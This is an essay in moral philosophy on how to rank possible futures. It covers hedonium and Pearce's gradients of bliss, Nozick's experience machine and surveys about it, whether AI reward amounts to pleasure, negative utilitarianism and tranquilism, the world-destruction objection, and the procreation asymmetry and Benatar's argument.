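Hedonium may be less intensely pleasurable than its advocates expect. In *The potatium shockwave*, Philip Trammell (2019) imagines robots that copy themselves and turn planets into pleasure, where each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Suppose a mild pleasure takes 1 unit of energy and one ten times as intense takes 100. Then 100 units can produce either a hundred mild pleasures, worth 100, or a single intense one, worth 10. The robots would do better to make each planet only moderately pleasant and move on to the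 next. If time were limited, they would generally improve each planet further, because spreading out brings diminishing returns.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce's programme in *The Hedonistic Imperative* is also about pleasure, but the result would look much more like human life. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Serious Stories*, Pearce argues that pain and malaise evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes spread, and that nanotechnology and genetic engineering can replace them with another way to motivate behaviour. He predicts that people will be able to put a precise date on the world's last unpleasant experience.

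Pain guides behaviour, so whatever replaces it must do the same. Pearce's proposal depends on the fact that differences in feeling can guide behaviour even if every feeling is pleasant. Suppose human moods now range from −10 to +10, and engineers move the range to between +70 and +100. A woman who touches a hot stove drops from 90 to 71 and pulls her hand away because 71 feels much worse. In uniform bliss, she would stay at 100 and leave her hand on the stove. The EA Forum page *David Pearce* gives his phrase for bliss that varies in this way, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", and contrasts it with indiscriminate, maxed-out bliss.

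People with such moods would still prefer some things to others. They could write novels, bring up children or support a losing football team, and Pearce stresses that his project is compatible with many values. A fun theorist could find most of what she wants there, but she would disagree with Pearce about heartbreak. In his world it would lower a person's mood from 95 to 72, while on Yudkowsky's path of courage it would still hurt.

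Classical utilitarians want the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. According to *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss for the foreseeable future, but once biotechnology is mature, their principle may require them to convert the world into utilitronium. The early utilitarians were writing for legislators, who did not have this option.

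Pearce is a negative utilitarian, for whom the moral task is to end suffering. This fits quite well with his promise of sublime wellbeing for everyone, because a negative utilitarian has no objection to joy that causes nobody pain and can choose among painless worlds on other grounds. The prospect of a joyful world attracts people who would never campaign for mere painlessness. Such a world also has a safety margin, since a mind whose worst day is a 70 has a long way to fall before it suffers. And it ends suffering without killing anyone, so Smart's ruler would no longer need to destroy humanity to end suffering.

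### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines that "superduper neuropsychologists" can give you any experience you like. You would seem to be finishing a masterpiece or getting to know a new friend, while your body floated in a tank and electrodes fed signals to your brain. He asks whether you should plug in for the rest of your life, and he expects people to refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody designed for them.

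In a second version, from 1989, friendly aliens offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others, and those who plug in forget that they did. If hedonists are right about wellbeing, the more pleasant life in the machine is better for the person who lives it. The refusal to plug in therefore seems to show that something besides experience matters.

Most people's preference for reality doesn't prove that reality is good for them, because they could be wrong, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people care about reality for its own sake because it really is good for them. Its strength then depends on how weak the rival explanations are, and for decades philosophers hardly looked for any. The philosopher Dan Weijers listed twenty-eight authors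 who had treated the thought experiment as a successful refutation of hedonism.

The experience machine is also a test of what is good for one person. A hedonist who wants the best future for everyone might stay out of it because she could then persuade two other people to plug in.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine, and then asked whether they wanted to leave it. In the group told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, only 3 students wanted to leave. In the group told nothing about their real lives, 13 did, and in the group told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 12 did.

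In the Monaco case, half the students stayed, although someone who wants pleasure and someone who wants reality should both leave. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives an everyday example. Researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Sixty percent of those used to a reliable, expensive supply chose to keep it, and 58% of those used to a cheaper, less reliable one kept theirs. Only 6% of each group chose the other group's combination.

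De Brigard's reversal keeps the bias but shifts it in favor of the machine. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that there may be no bias at all, because people who leave the machine lose their friends and home, and it is rational to want to keep those.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to make the machine and reality equally familiar options. He surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one scenario. In Nozick's original scenario, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. About a third of them gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might malfunction. Another 77 students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine.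 He must now choose one permanently. About 55% said that the machine would be best for him.

Support for reality had fallen by about 40 percentage points. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributes 16 of those points to cutting irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making the machine as familiar as reality. Status quo bias in the narrow sense therefore explains 12 of the 40 points. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens the pull of one's own familiar life, so the bias might explain up to 24 points. After all these changes, about 45% still wanted reality for Boris, though the machine offered him a far more enjoyable life.

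Those who chose the machine for him need not be hedonists either. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) suggests that many of them value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and put it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose the real life. Of the other eight, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

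The survey did not offer "equally good" as an answer, which is the one a hedonist would want to choose. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 explained their choice by saying it made no difference. A more serious worry is that people could choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should then choose it. So Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, and the responses to the original Boris story show that about half of the students would trade it for a great deal more pleasure.

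Later surveys suggest that much of this weight comes from people's ties to others. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, 42% of 140 American adults said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. Weijers told another 101 that their family and friends had all moved into their own machines and would be permanently out of contact. Of this group, 68% accepted, though the machine offered only simulated versions of those people. Yudkowsky would presumably still refuse, because he cares whether the person he loves is a lifelike chatbot. In the first survey, people who had often felt depressed that week were more likely to accept, but Weijers tested many traits at once without correcting for it, so this result may be due to chance.

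Answers also depend a good deal on the wording. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29% of their participants would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them the pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experience pill asks a different question, since someone who takes it still perceives the real world, though their feelings may not fit it. Philosophers don't seem to judge such cases much better than lay people do. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found philosophers only slightly more consistent from one version to the next.

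None of these machines resembles hedonium, because they all offer novels, friends and adventures, or at least the experience of them. Kelly Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and 5.3% said yes.

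Critics reply that asking about everyone invites moral judgments, when the question should be what is good for a single person. That objection is fair against a test of wellbeing, but much weaker here, where the subject is whether such a future would be good. The better reply is that people may imagine being bored or disgusted by the machine, though nobody attached to it would be.

De Brigard still takes the hedonists' side on reality, adding in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. On the evidence so far, Nozick's machine is a less decisive argument than textbooks made it, and a hedonist can attribute much of the refusal to habit, misreading and loyalty to friends. Inglis's 5.3% is harder for her to answer, because she can claim that the other 94.7% are wrong but not that they secretly agree with her.

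### Reward without pleasure

The bliss future is defined as one whose minds feel ecstasy. Engineers who wanted to build such minds would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded, and the obvious measure, reward, is unreliable.

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, reward is a number that a program receives after it acts. Training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely, and the process involves no feeling. A thermostat also has a target, but hardly anyone thinks it feels pleasure when the room reaches the set temperature. Humans can also get what they crave without enjoying it, like the addicts in Parfit's example. If a civilisation filled the galaxy with machines that always reached their goals but felt nothing, a hedonist would have to value that future at zero, the same as an empty one.

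The scores that guide an agent's choices don't show whether it feels good or bad either. Their zero point is a convention, like the zero on the scale for futures, and Yudkowsky notes in *Serious Stories* that adding a trillion to every outcome's score doesn't change the agent's choices. Two machines could always make the same choices even if one scored outcomes from −10 to 0 and the other from 0 to 10. If the scores were feelings, the first machine would never have a good moment and the second would never have a bad one. We can't tell from their choices which machine is which, or whether either feels anything. For the same reason, Pearce's proposal can raise everyone's mood without ruining their judgment.

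Researchers have started looking for better evidence. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) recounts how Ren and colleagues asked language models which of two experiences had made them happier. The researchers claim to have measured only "functional pleasure and pain" and take no position on whether the models are conscious. Another approach borrows a test from animal research, which checks whether an animal keeps returning to a place where it once received a pleasant drug. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) predicts that an artificial agent would behave this way and argues that its preference would have a subjective side, but it bases this argument on the agent's inner mechanism, not on its passing the test.

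Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism begins with this problem. A hot bath and a good joke are both pleasant but feel very different, so it isn't clear what they share. If pleasure is a special quality of feeling, a machine could have goals without having any pleasure. If pleasure is instead a matter of desire, an AI that has desires might have pleasures too, a possibility that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises. Reward would then be closer to pleasure, though a number in a training program is still not obviously a desire.

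A hedonist can accept all of this and remain a hedonist, but it makes building hedonium a gamble. Suppose that minds much like ours almost certainly produce 1 unit of pleasure per unit of energy. A stripped-down design would produce 1,000 units if it felt anything, but there is only a 1% chance that it does. Its expected yield is 10 units, ten times that of minds like ours, so a hedonist who goes by expected value should build it, even though there is a 99% chance of filling the universe with matter that feels nothing. This calculation leaves out the risk that the design produces pain by mistake.

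### Where hedonists would put the bliss future

To rank the four sample futures, a hedonist needs only an estimate of how everyone feels at a typical moment. The levels below are invented, and the number of minds in the bliss future is at the low end of "trillions".

| Future | Who feels what | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 1 trillion minds at +10 | 10 trillion |
| Rich | 9,999,990,000 people at +5, and 10,000 at −1,000 | about 50 billion |
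| Calm | 10 billion people at +1 | 10 billion |
| Empty | nobody | 0 |

The agony in the rich future takes only 10 million off a total of about 50 billion. The calm future would be better only if each of the ten thousand sufferers were at about −4 million or lower, which would make a moment of agony at least four million times as bad as a moment of mild contentment is good. A hedonist could reach that figure only by giving pain a lot of extra weight.

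The bliss future's rank depends on whether repeated experiences count. Its minds repeat the same ten seconds of ecstasy for a million years, and the table counts every repetition in full. Most hedonists would do the same, because a second headache is bad even if it feels exactly like the first. Someone who thought that identical experiences add nothing would give the whole million years the value of ten seconds of ecstasy.

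Hedonists and fun theorists would most likely both rank the rich future above the calm one, and the calm one above the empty one, but they disagree about the bliss future. A fun theorist puts it third, perhaps barely above the empty future, while a hedonist puts it first and considers it 200 times as valuable as the rich one. If no feasible future were better than the bliss future, a hedonist would give the rich future a value of 0.005 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale.

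## The view that a future is good when it is free of suffering

When hedonists add up the value of the rich future, the agony of ten thousand people hardly changes the total. Suffering-focused thinkers reject that calculation. Some think agony should count for much more than joy of the same intensity. Others think joy adds no value, so it cannot offset the agony.

The best-known theory in this family is negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimise suffering. Its supporters disagree about whether happiness counts at all. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord divided the theory into four types and argued against all of them.

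- *Absolute*: only suffering counts.
- *Lexical*: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. (The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.)
- *Lexical threshold*: there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh, though happiness can outweigh less than that.
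- *Weak*: enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

Ord gives the example of a woman who pricks her thumb on a thorn while enjoying the scent of a rose. On an absolute view, it would have been better if she had never gone near the rose, however much she enjoyed it. The same is true on a lexical view, though without the thorn the scent would have made the moment better than nothing. On a threshold view, the scent can make up for the thorn, but perhaps nothing could make up for burning to death. On a weak view with a weight of ten, the scent makes up for the thorn only if the pleasure is at least ten times as great as the pain.

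Ord does not object to people who weigh happiness and suffering equally but think that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good. They are classical utilitarians who prioritize this for practical reasons, and in a future without suffering they would turn to creating happiness.

He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Magnus Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Thomas Metzinger, for example, has proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism". Vinding adds that many more philosophers give suffering priority over happiness without being utilitarians.

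### Why joy might add nothing

Anyone who holds an absolute view needs to explain why most people think that they have been happy at times and that it was good. Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, finds an explanation in Buddhism and in the Greek philosopher Epicurus. He holds that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it, and that stronger cravings make it worse. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, such as wanting a cigarette or wanting a headache to stop.

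Hedonists place experiences on a scale that runs from bad through neutral to good. Gloor's scale has flawless experiences at the top and runs only downwards. He puts ecstasy at the top, along with meditative calm and complete absorption in music, and he thinks dreamless sleep belongs there too. For Gloor, pleasure is useful because it fills a person's attention and displaces cravings. Someone at work who longs for the beach may get into an enjoyable conversation and forget the longing, and she then no longer has a problem, even though she is still not at the beach.

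Gloor argues that the craving makes pain bad, and cites as evidence pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. If nobody has a reason to relieve such pain, then the sensation alone does not make ordinary pain bad. This supports his account of suffering more than his account of joy. Gloor acknowledges that a hedonist could agree that pain is harmless when it doesn't bother the person feeling it, and still think that a very happy moment is better than a contented one.

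In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige starts from preferences instead of feelings. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, a frustrated preference makes a world worse, and satisfying a preference only prevents that. This handles Parfit's addictive drug well, since satisfying a craving that the drug created leaves the addict no better off than if she had never taken it. But it also implies, less plausibly, that someone who wishes to write a great novel and does so is no better off, as far as that wish goes, than someone who never had the wish.

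Fehige's theory and tranquilism can lead to different evaluations of the same life. A man whose friends secretly despise him has a flawless experience by Gloor's standard if he craves nothing. But he wants real friends, and on Fehige's theory that frustrated preference counts against his life even if he never finds out.

Ajantaival calls these theories minimalist views. They hold that nothing has positive final value and that one state is better than another only if it contains fewer bads. The bads need not be feelings or frustrated preferences. A minimalist can also use an objective list of bads, on which ignorance, manipulation and unfinished projects make a life worse and a life with none of them is untroubled. Ajantaival compares such a life with a "rollercoaster" life, which contains long stretches of unbearable agony and enough joy to leave a positive balance. If goods can always offset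 bads, the rollercoaster life is better once its joys are large enough. The example is a good reason to doubt unlimited offsetting, but it doesn't support minimalism in particular, because a lexical threshold would also rule out preferring the rollercoaster life.

Simon Knutsson (2017) holds that joy adds nothing because nobody has ever had a positive experience. When he examines his own greatest accomplishments, he finds mainly relief. If he called a spa visit pleasant, he would mean that it involved less discomfort than usual. Many people would say their own experience is nothing like this. Knutsson thinks they may disagree with him about which experiences to call positive rather than be misreading their feelings. He is unsure what more anyone can say about it. If that is the disagreement, introspection won't settle it.

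### The case these views share

Someone can accept that pleasure is good and still think that suffering comes first. Suppose a doctor gets two calls, one from a person with a kidney stone and one from a person who is having a nice evening and would like a drug that makes it ecstatic. Only the first call is an emergency, even if the ecstasy would be as intense as the pain. Popper went as far as to write that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain".

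Ord suspects that such cases confuse the importance of relieving suffering with concern for the worst off, because the person in pain is also the one who is worse off. To separate the two, he asks whether you would rather spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. People who choose the wretched person, or even hesitate, are at least partly moved by concern for the worst off. The test is useful, but this concern doesn't explain every case. Suppose the doctor has only one patient and can either stop an hour of migraine or give her an equally intense hour of ecstasy later. Most doctors would surely still treat the migraine, even though there is no worse-off person to favor.

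Suffering-focused thinkers also argue that a contented person lacks nothing. Gloor imagines lying in bed at three in the morning, warm, half asleep and free of worries. You could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life nearby, but you would have to get up and walk through the cold for a minute, and you would have forgotten it all by the time you next woke. You might go because you have decided that you want a life with a lot of pleasure in it, or because imagining the pleasure makes you crave it. But staying in bed also seems perfectly acceptable, and you have no problem there that needs solving.

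The example makes it plausible that someone can pass up a great pleasure and not miss it, but that doesn't mean the pleasure would have been worth nothing. People often decline things that would be good for them, and here the loss of memory takes away much of what they might have valued about the night. Still, those who think tranquilism is absurd have reason to consider why they would stay in bed.

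The third argument is that happiness for some people cannot justify misery for others. In 1963 Popper wrote, "We should never attempt to balance anybody's misery against somebody else's happiness". Classical utilitarians do balance them, and Vinding points out that, under their theory, creating a vast amount of extreme suffering would be worthwhile if it made enough very happy people even happier. Many people find that monstrous, since the victims get nothing in return and those who benefit were already doing well.

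Ord agrees that there is something abhorrent about building a utopia on the forced suffering of innocent people, but he thinks this is because doing so uses the victims as a means. He says it would still seem wrong if the utopia involved less suffering overall than the alternative society. The rich future helps to test his explanation, because nobody there inflicts the agony and nobody's enjoyment depends on it. A reader who still thinks that the other people's joys can't make up for what the ten thousand go through must be objecting to the balance itself, not to exploitation.

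### What joy is for

None of these thinkers wants a world where people do nothing but relieve pain. In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) assumes for the sake of argument that only suffering matters in itself, then gives reasons to value other things. A person who works without rest may burn out and take years to recover. Friendship prevents loneliness, and people whose own needs are met find it easier to care about strangers. Children at play learn social skills they will need ten years later, and they learn them better if nobody reminds them of the purpose. Arguing with friends lets people safely test political ideas before acting on them, and novels can teach readers about other people's needs without involving them in real quarrels.

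Such benefits can be very large, so a friendship can matter a great deal even if its value is instrumental, and the friends don't have to think of it as a tool. But Ajantaival argues that on a purely suffering-focused view, endless learning or recreation would not be valuable for its own sake, because at some point people should use what they have learned to help others.

This limit matters a great deal in a future where nobody needs help. Suppose the last suffering ended centuries ago, and a mathematician called Mira has spent eighty years on one problem. She would be miserable without it, so even someone who cares only about suffering would want her to carry on. Then a chemist invents a harmless pill that would make her perfectly content to look at a wall. Nobody needs her theorem, and her friends have all taken the pill and won't miss her. If she took it too, a tranquilist who counts only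 experiences would see no loss, but Yudkowsky would think she had lost almost everything that made her life worth living.

An antifrustrationist can partly agree with Yudkowsky. Mira wants to prove the theorem, and if the pill stops her, that preference is frustrated. But suppose engineers designing the next generation can make either people who long to prove theorems or people who are happy with the wall. If everyone would get what they want either way, Fehige's theory gives the engineers no reason to prefer the mathematicians. The theory can explain why it is bad to take a project away from someone, but not why a future with projects is better than one without them, which is fun theorists' main claim.

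Critics object that a theory with only one value leaves out most of what people care about. Many suffering-focused thinkers can agree, because they hold that other things matter too, only less urgently. Gloor says that tranquilism is about the value of experiences and is not a complete moral theory. When critics bring up great moments, such as first holding one's newborn child or winning a world championship after a lifetime of training, he replies that their appeal comes largely from what they mean in a person's life, and that they would lose much of that appeal if they rested on fake memories. Yudkowsky would agree and would conclude that real achievement is good in itself, a conclusion Gloor leaves room for.

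The objection has more force against someone who believes that suffering is the only thing of final value, positive or negative. Ajantaival sees an advantage in having one common measure, since it gives people a way to resolve conflicts between, say, autonomy and safety. Fun theory has nothing comparable. Still, being able to measure everything in suffering is no evidence that nothing else matters, and the case of Mira suggests that something does. A minimalist has to hold that our sense of loss comes from habits formed in a world where discovery and friendship prevent suffering. That may be true of some of it, but the sense of loss remains even when we are told explicitly that nobody will suffer.

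### The world-destruction objection

Negative utilitarianism is still usually dismissed because of Smart's objection that it would give a ruler a duty to destroy humanity painlessly. Knutsson traces the objection to 1955, three years before Smart's article, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory that goods cannot counterbalance some evils. Ord adds that the destruction need not be painless, because a violent end would involve little suffering compared with what everyday life would otherwise bring.

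Knutsson replies that rival forms of utilitarianism face the same problem. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise instantly and painlessly if they would otherwise experience some mild, brief suffering. Traditional (or classical) utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise with no suffering at all and replace them with beings who have slightly more wellbeing in total. The bliss future illustrates this, because a hedonist who wanted to build it would have a reason to use the matter that now makes up people. Dale Jamieson described a similar replacement argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, philosophers have hardly mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's argument.

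Traditional and negative utilitarians can both answer that killing everyone would be a bad idea in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and nobody left to help them. If all the animals died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Knutsson considers artificial intelligence one of the most feasible ways to cause human extinction, but it might then spread through space and create many more sentient beings. No negative utilitarian should want to take that risk. Both kinds of utilitarian also have reason to cooperate with people who hold other values. Knutsson finds no reply of this sort that works better for traditional utilitarians than for negative ones.

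He goes further and argues that killing to prevent suffering is the less objectionable of the two. People accept killing most readily when it prevents something worse, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a person about to attack the public. These comparisons don't fit the paradise very well, because the animal escapes severe pain and the officer stops an attacker, while the inhabitants of the paradise face only mild suffering and threaten nobody.

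Even so, Knutsson seems right in his main point, that someone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could require mass killing should not switch to traditional utilitarianism, which could require it too. This reply doesn't work against people who think that everyone has a right not to be killed, since they can reject both theories. It also doesn't answer an objection about value. Traditional utilitarianism would have the victims replaced by happy beings, whereas the killing that negative utilitarianism could require would leave nobody, and the theory implies that losing even a near-perfect world this way is no loss. Knutsson deliberately sets that objection aside to concentrate on killing, but it matters more for comparing possible futures.

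Some have tried to avoid the duty by changing what counts as bad. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) replaces negative utilitarianism's hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs. Vinding notes that on a version based on preferences, killing a person who wants to live is bad even if she feels nothing. This may not be enough over a million years, because the frustrated preferences of all future generations could far outnumber those of everyone alive today. A rule against killing, which some suffering-focused philosophers accept, is a firmer barrier, but it only limits what people may do to bring about an empty world and doesn't make that world any worse.

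### Ord's objections and Vinding's answers

Ord attacks the absolute view with an example about value alone. A utopia full of love and excitement, and without suffering, is about to lose almost all of its happiness, leaving its people only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. On an absolute view it doesn't matter whether this happens, but Ord thinks one would have to be crazy to choose the duller world.

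Vinding objects that words like "threat" and "lose" make readers picture disappointed people, when by stipulation nobody in the second world minds. He prefers to start with no world and ask whether to create blissful people or perfectly untroubled ones. Put this way, he says, it isn't clear that choosing the untroubled world would be wrong. This framing is fairer, but an absolute view requires the stronger claim that the two worlds are exactly equal in value. A person could think it permissible to create the untroubled people and still think the blissful world would be somewhat better. A lexical view allows for this by letting happiness break ties.

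But a lexical view implies that it would be right to reduce everyone in the utopia to muzak and potatoes to prevent the single pinprick from the rose, even though the woman herself thinks the scent was worth it. Vinding answers that the woman at the moment of pain is a victim, and that pleasure at another moment does nothing to relieve that pain. This treats the moments of one life almost as if they were different people. The woman, who is the only person the thorn hurt, presumably doesn't see it that way.

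Ord thinks lexical thresholds require an implausible jump between two nearly identical amounts of suffering, while Vinding rejects the arithmetic behind this argument. They also disagree about weak views, on which a unit of suffering matters more than a unit of happiness. Ord asks what this could mean, since neither has a natural unit. If the units measure moral importance, then one unit of each matters equally by definition. If they measure how much something changes a person's wellbeing, the view implies that some exchanges that benefit everyone are bad. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each person gains 5 on balance, but if suffering is given ten times the weight, it counts as 50, and the exchange makes the world worse by 40 for each person in it.

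Vinding suggests measuring pain and pleasure by how intense they feel. On a weak view, an intense pain is then worse for someone than an equally intense pleasure is good for her. Because her wellbeing already includes the extra weight given to pain, an exchange that benefits everyone can no longer be bad overall. This answers the charge of incoherence if it makes sense to compare the intensity of pain and pleasure, an assumption Vinding himself calls questionable.

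It also means that a runner who gladly accepts an hour of pain for ten minutes of exhilaration may be wrong about what is good for her. Vinding accepts that people make such mistakes, and gives smoking as an example. He also doubts that the everyday exchanges Ord mentions trade suffering purely for happiness, since going to the gym prevents ill health and sprinting for a bus to the theatre spares a person the embarrassment of arriving late. He adds that people might refuse to go through intense suffering for a larger amount of pleasure, and a classical utilitarian would have to say that they were making a mistake. Both have a point, because anyone who fixes a single exchange rate for everybody, whether one to one or ten to one, will disagree with some people about what is good for them.

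Ord also considers what follows if the average human life contains more bad than good, as many negative utilitarians believe. Other things being equal, it would then be good if one's mother died, and the best health service would save as few lives as possible. Vinding replies that other things are not equal, because a life can prevent far more suffering than it contains. He adds that a classical utilitarian would have to approve of the mother's death if it made way for enough isolated minds in pure bliss. As with world destruction, this shows that classical utilitarianism has implications at least as uncomfortable. But on an absolute view the mother's happiness still has no value, which was part of what troubled Ord.

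### How the four sample futures rank

On an absolute view, the empty, calm and bliss futures tie for first place, and the rich future comes last because it is the only one with any suffering. Its operas and voyages on Titan don't count in its favor, and it would still come last if its only suffering were one person's toothache rather than the agony of ten thousand people. A tranquilist might rank the calm future very slightly below the other two, since its people don't suffer in the ordinary sense but may sometimes crave their supper. A lexical view breaks the tie by happiness, so it ranks the futures, from best to worst, as bliss, calm, empty and rich.

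On an absolute view, an empty future is at least as good as any other, so people who hold that view can't use Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. Extinction could even be worse than the calm future if it left wild animals behind to suffer.

A weak view has no single ranking, because the order depends on how much weight suffering gets. The table uses the hedonist's invented figures. Whatever the weight, the bliss future scores 10 trillion, the calm future 10 billion and the empty future 0.

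| Weight of suffering | Total for the rich future | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 49.9 billion | bliss, rich, calm, empty |
| 4,500 | about 5 billion | bliss, calm, rich, empty |
| 6,000 | about −10 billion | bliss, calm, empty, rich |

Giving suffering a weight of ten doesn't change the hedonist's ranking. The calm future overtakes the rich one at a weight of about 4,000, and the empty future does so at about 5,000. The bliss future stays first only because the table measures happiness as a hedonist would. A fun theorist who gave suffering extra weight would rank it much lower.

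Ord's definition of a weak view allows the weight given to suffering to vary with its amount. Someone might weight a broken heart or a blistered finger at little more than one to one, and the worst agony at 6,000 to one. She could accept almost everything on Yudkowsky's path of courage but would still prefer an empty universe to the rich future.

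## Is it a loss if happy people never exist?

Almost everyone who could live in the rich future has yet to be born. With ten billion people alive at any time for a million years, it would hold ten trillion people even if each lived for a thousand years. The eight billion alive today are less than a thousandth of that number. Fun theorists and hedonists count the happiness of all ten trillion in favor of the rich future. But people who never exist don't miss their happiness. If their absence is no loss, the only benefits that count in favor of a long future are those to people who will exist anyway.

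In an example from Thornley, you can give $4,500 to a malaria charity and save a child, who will live another 70 good years. Or you can give it to a group that works against nuclear war and raise the chance that humanity survives this century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity survives, the future will contain a hundred quadrillion good lives, so the second donation adds ten good lives in expectation. Someone who thinks it is no loss if those future lives never begin has no reason to weigh them against the child's life.

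### Making people happy and making happy people

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke without making anyone else better or worse off. Zeke would suffer for sixty years and never be happy, so pressing the button is clearly wrong. Now suppose another button would create Zoe, who would have sixty years of happiness. Many people feel free not to press it. The procreation asymmetry is the view that both reactions are right, because the misery in a possible life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness is no reason to create it.

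The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its slogan in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He had already defended it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), where he asks whose happiness a happy birth increases. If the average person has a happiness of 1 and a new child would have 2, the birth raises the average without making anyone who already existed happier. The child isn't happier than before either, because the child didn't exist before. Narveson compares the parents to a king who promises to make the people of Fervia happier and then annexes a city of happy Martians.

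By the same reasoning, a miserable child is no unhappier than he was before birth. Narveson grants this, and bases the other half of the asymmetry, that we shouldn't have miserable children, on a duty to help anyone who is suffering. A couple can breach that duty by knowingly having a child in incurable pain, but not by staying childless, since then there is no child to help. Staying childless doesn't breach a duty to make people happy either. But if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would breach it by having nearly any child, because nearly every child is likely to fall short. Narveson noticed this and concluded that we have no such duty. So he gets the asymmetry partly by choosing which duties to start from.

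His comparison with promises has held up better. People should keep their promises, but nobody thinks they should make as many as possible just to have more to keep. Frick (2014) develops the parallel in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, arguing that our reasons to make someone's life go well are conditional on that person's existence. Li argues in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons* that desires are similar, because the fact that you would satisfy a desire is no reason to acquire it, as Parfit's example of an addictive drug illustrates.

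Aaron (2022) notes that many people who accept the asymmetry agree that we have a reason to turn an existing neutral life into a happy one. This raises a puzzle. Creating a neutral life seems neither good nor bad, and then making it happy seems good, so it is hard to see how doing both could be no better than doing neither. A defender of the asymmetry can again appeal to the parallel with promises. Making a promise and keeping it is no better than never making it, although anyone who has made it has a strong reason to keep it. This answer is consistent, but it treats happiness as something we owe to people, whereas fun theorists think a life of discovery and friendship is good to have in the world even if nobody was owed it.

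### Benatar's table

The South African philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), compares a world where a person exists with a world where that person never does. For a woman called Jane, the comparison looks like this:

| | Jane exists | Jane never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present: bad | absent: good |
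| Pleasure | present: good | absent: not bad |

The entries for Jane's non-existence are comparative. The absence of her pain is good because it is better than the pain she would have felt. The absence of her pleasure is "not bad" because it is not worse than the pleasure she would have felt. Benatar's reason is that nobody is there to be deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference, so Jane's parents would have harmed her by having her even if she had ninety years of joy and one headache.

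The argument depends on the bottom right-hand cell. Nobody enjoys the absence of Jane's pain, yet Benatar counts it as an advantage because it is better judged by the interests of the Jane who would have existed. Judged by the same interests, the absence of her pleasure is worse. Benatar criticizes the philosopher Rivka Weinberg for applying her principle selectively when she compares existing with not existing, and his critics could say much the same of him.

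He answers that the table explains four common beliefs better than anything else. People think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. They find it odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to remain childless because the child would suffer. They can regret, for a child's sake, having brought it into a miserable life, but they can't regret, for a child's sake, that it never existed. And they are sad about people who suffer far away, but not about the absence of happy people on uninhabited planets.

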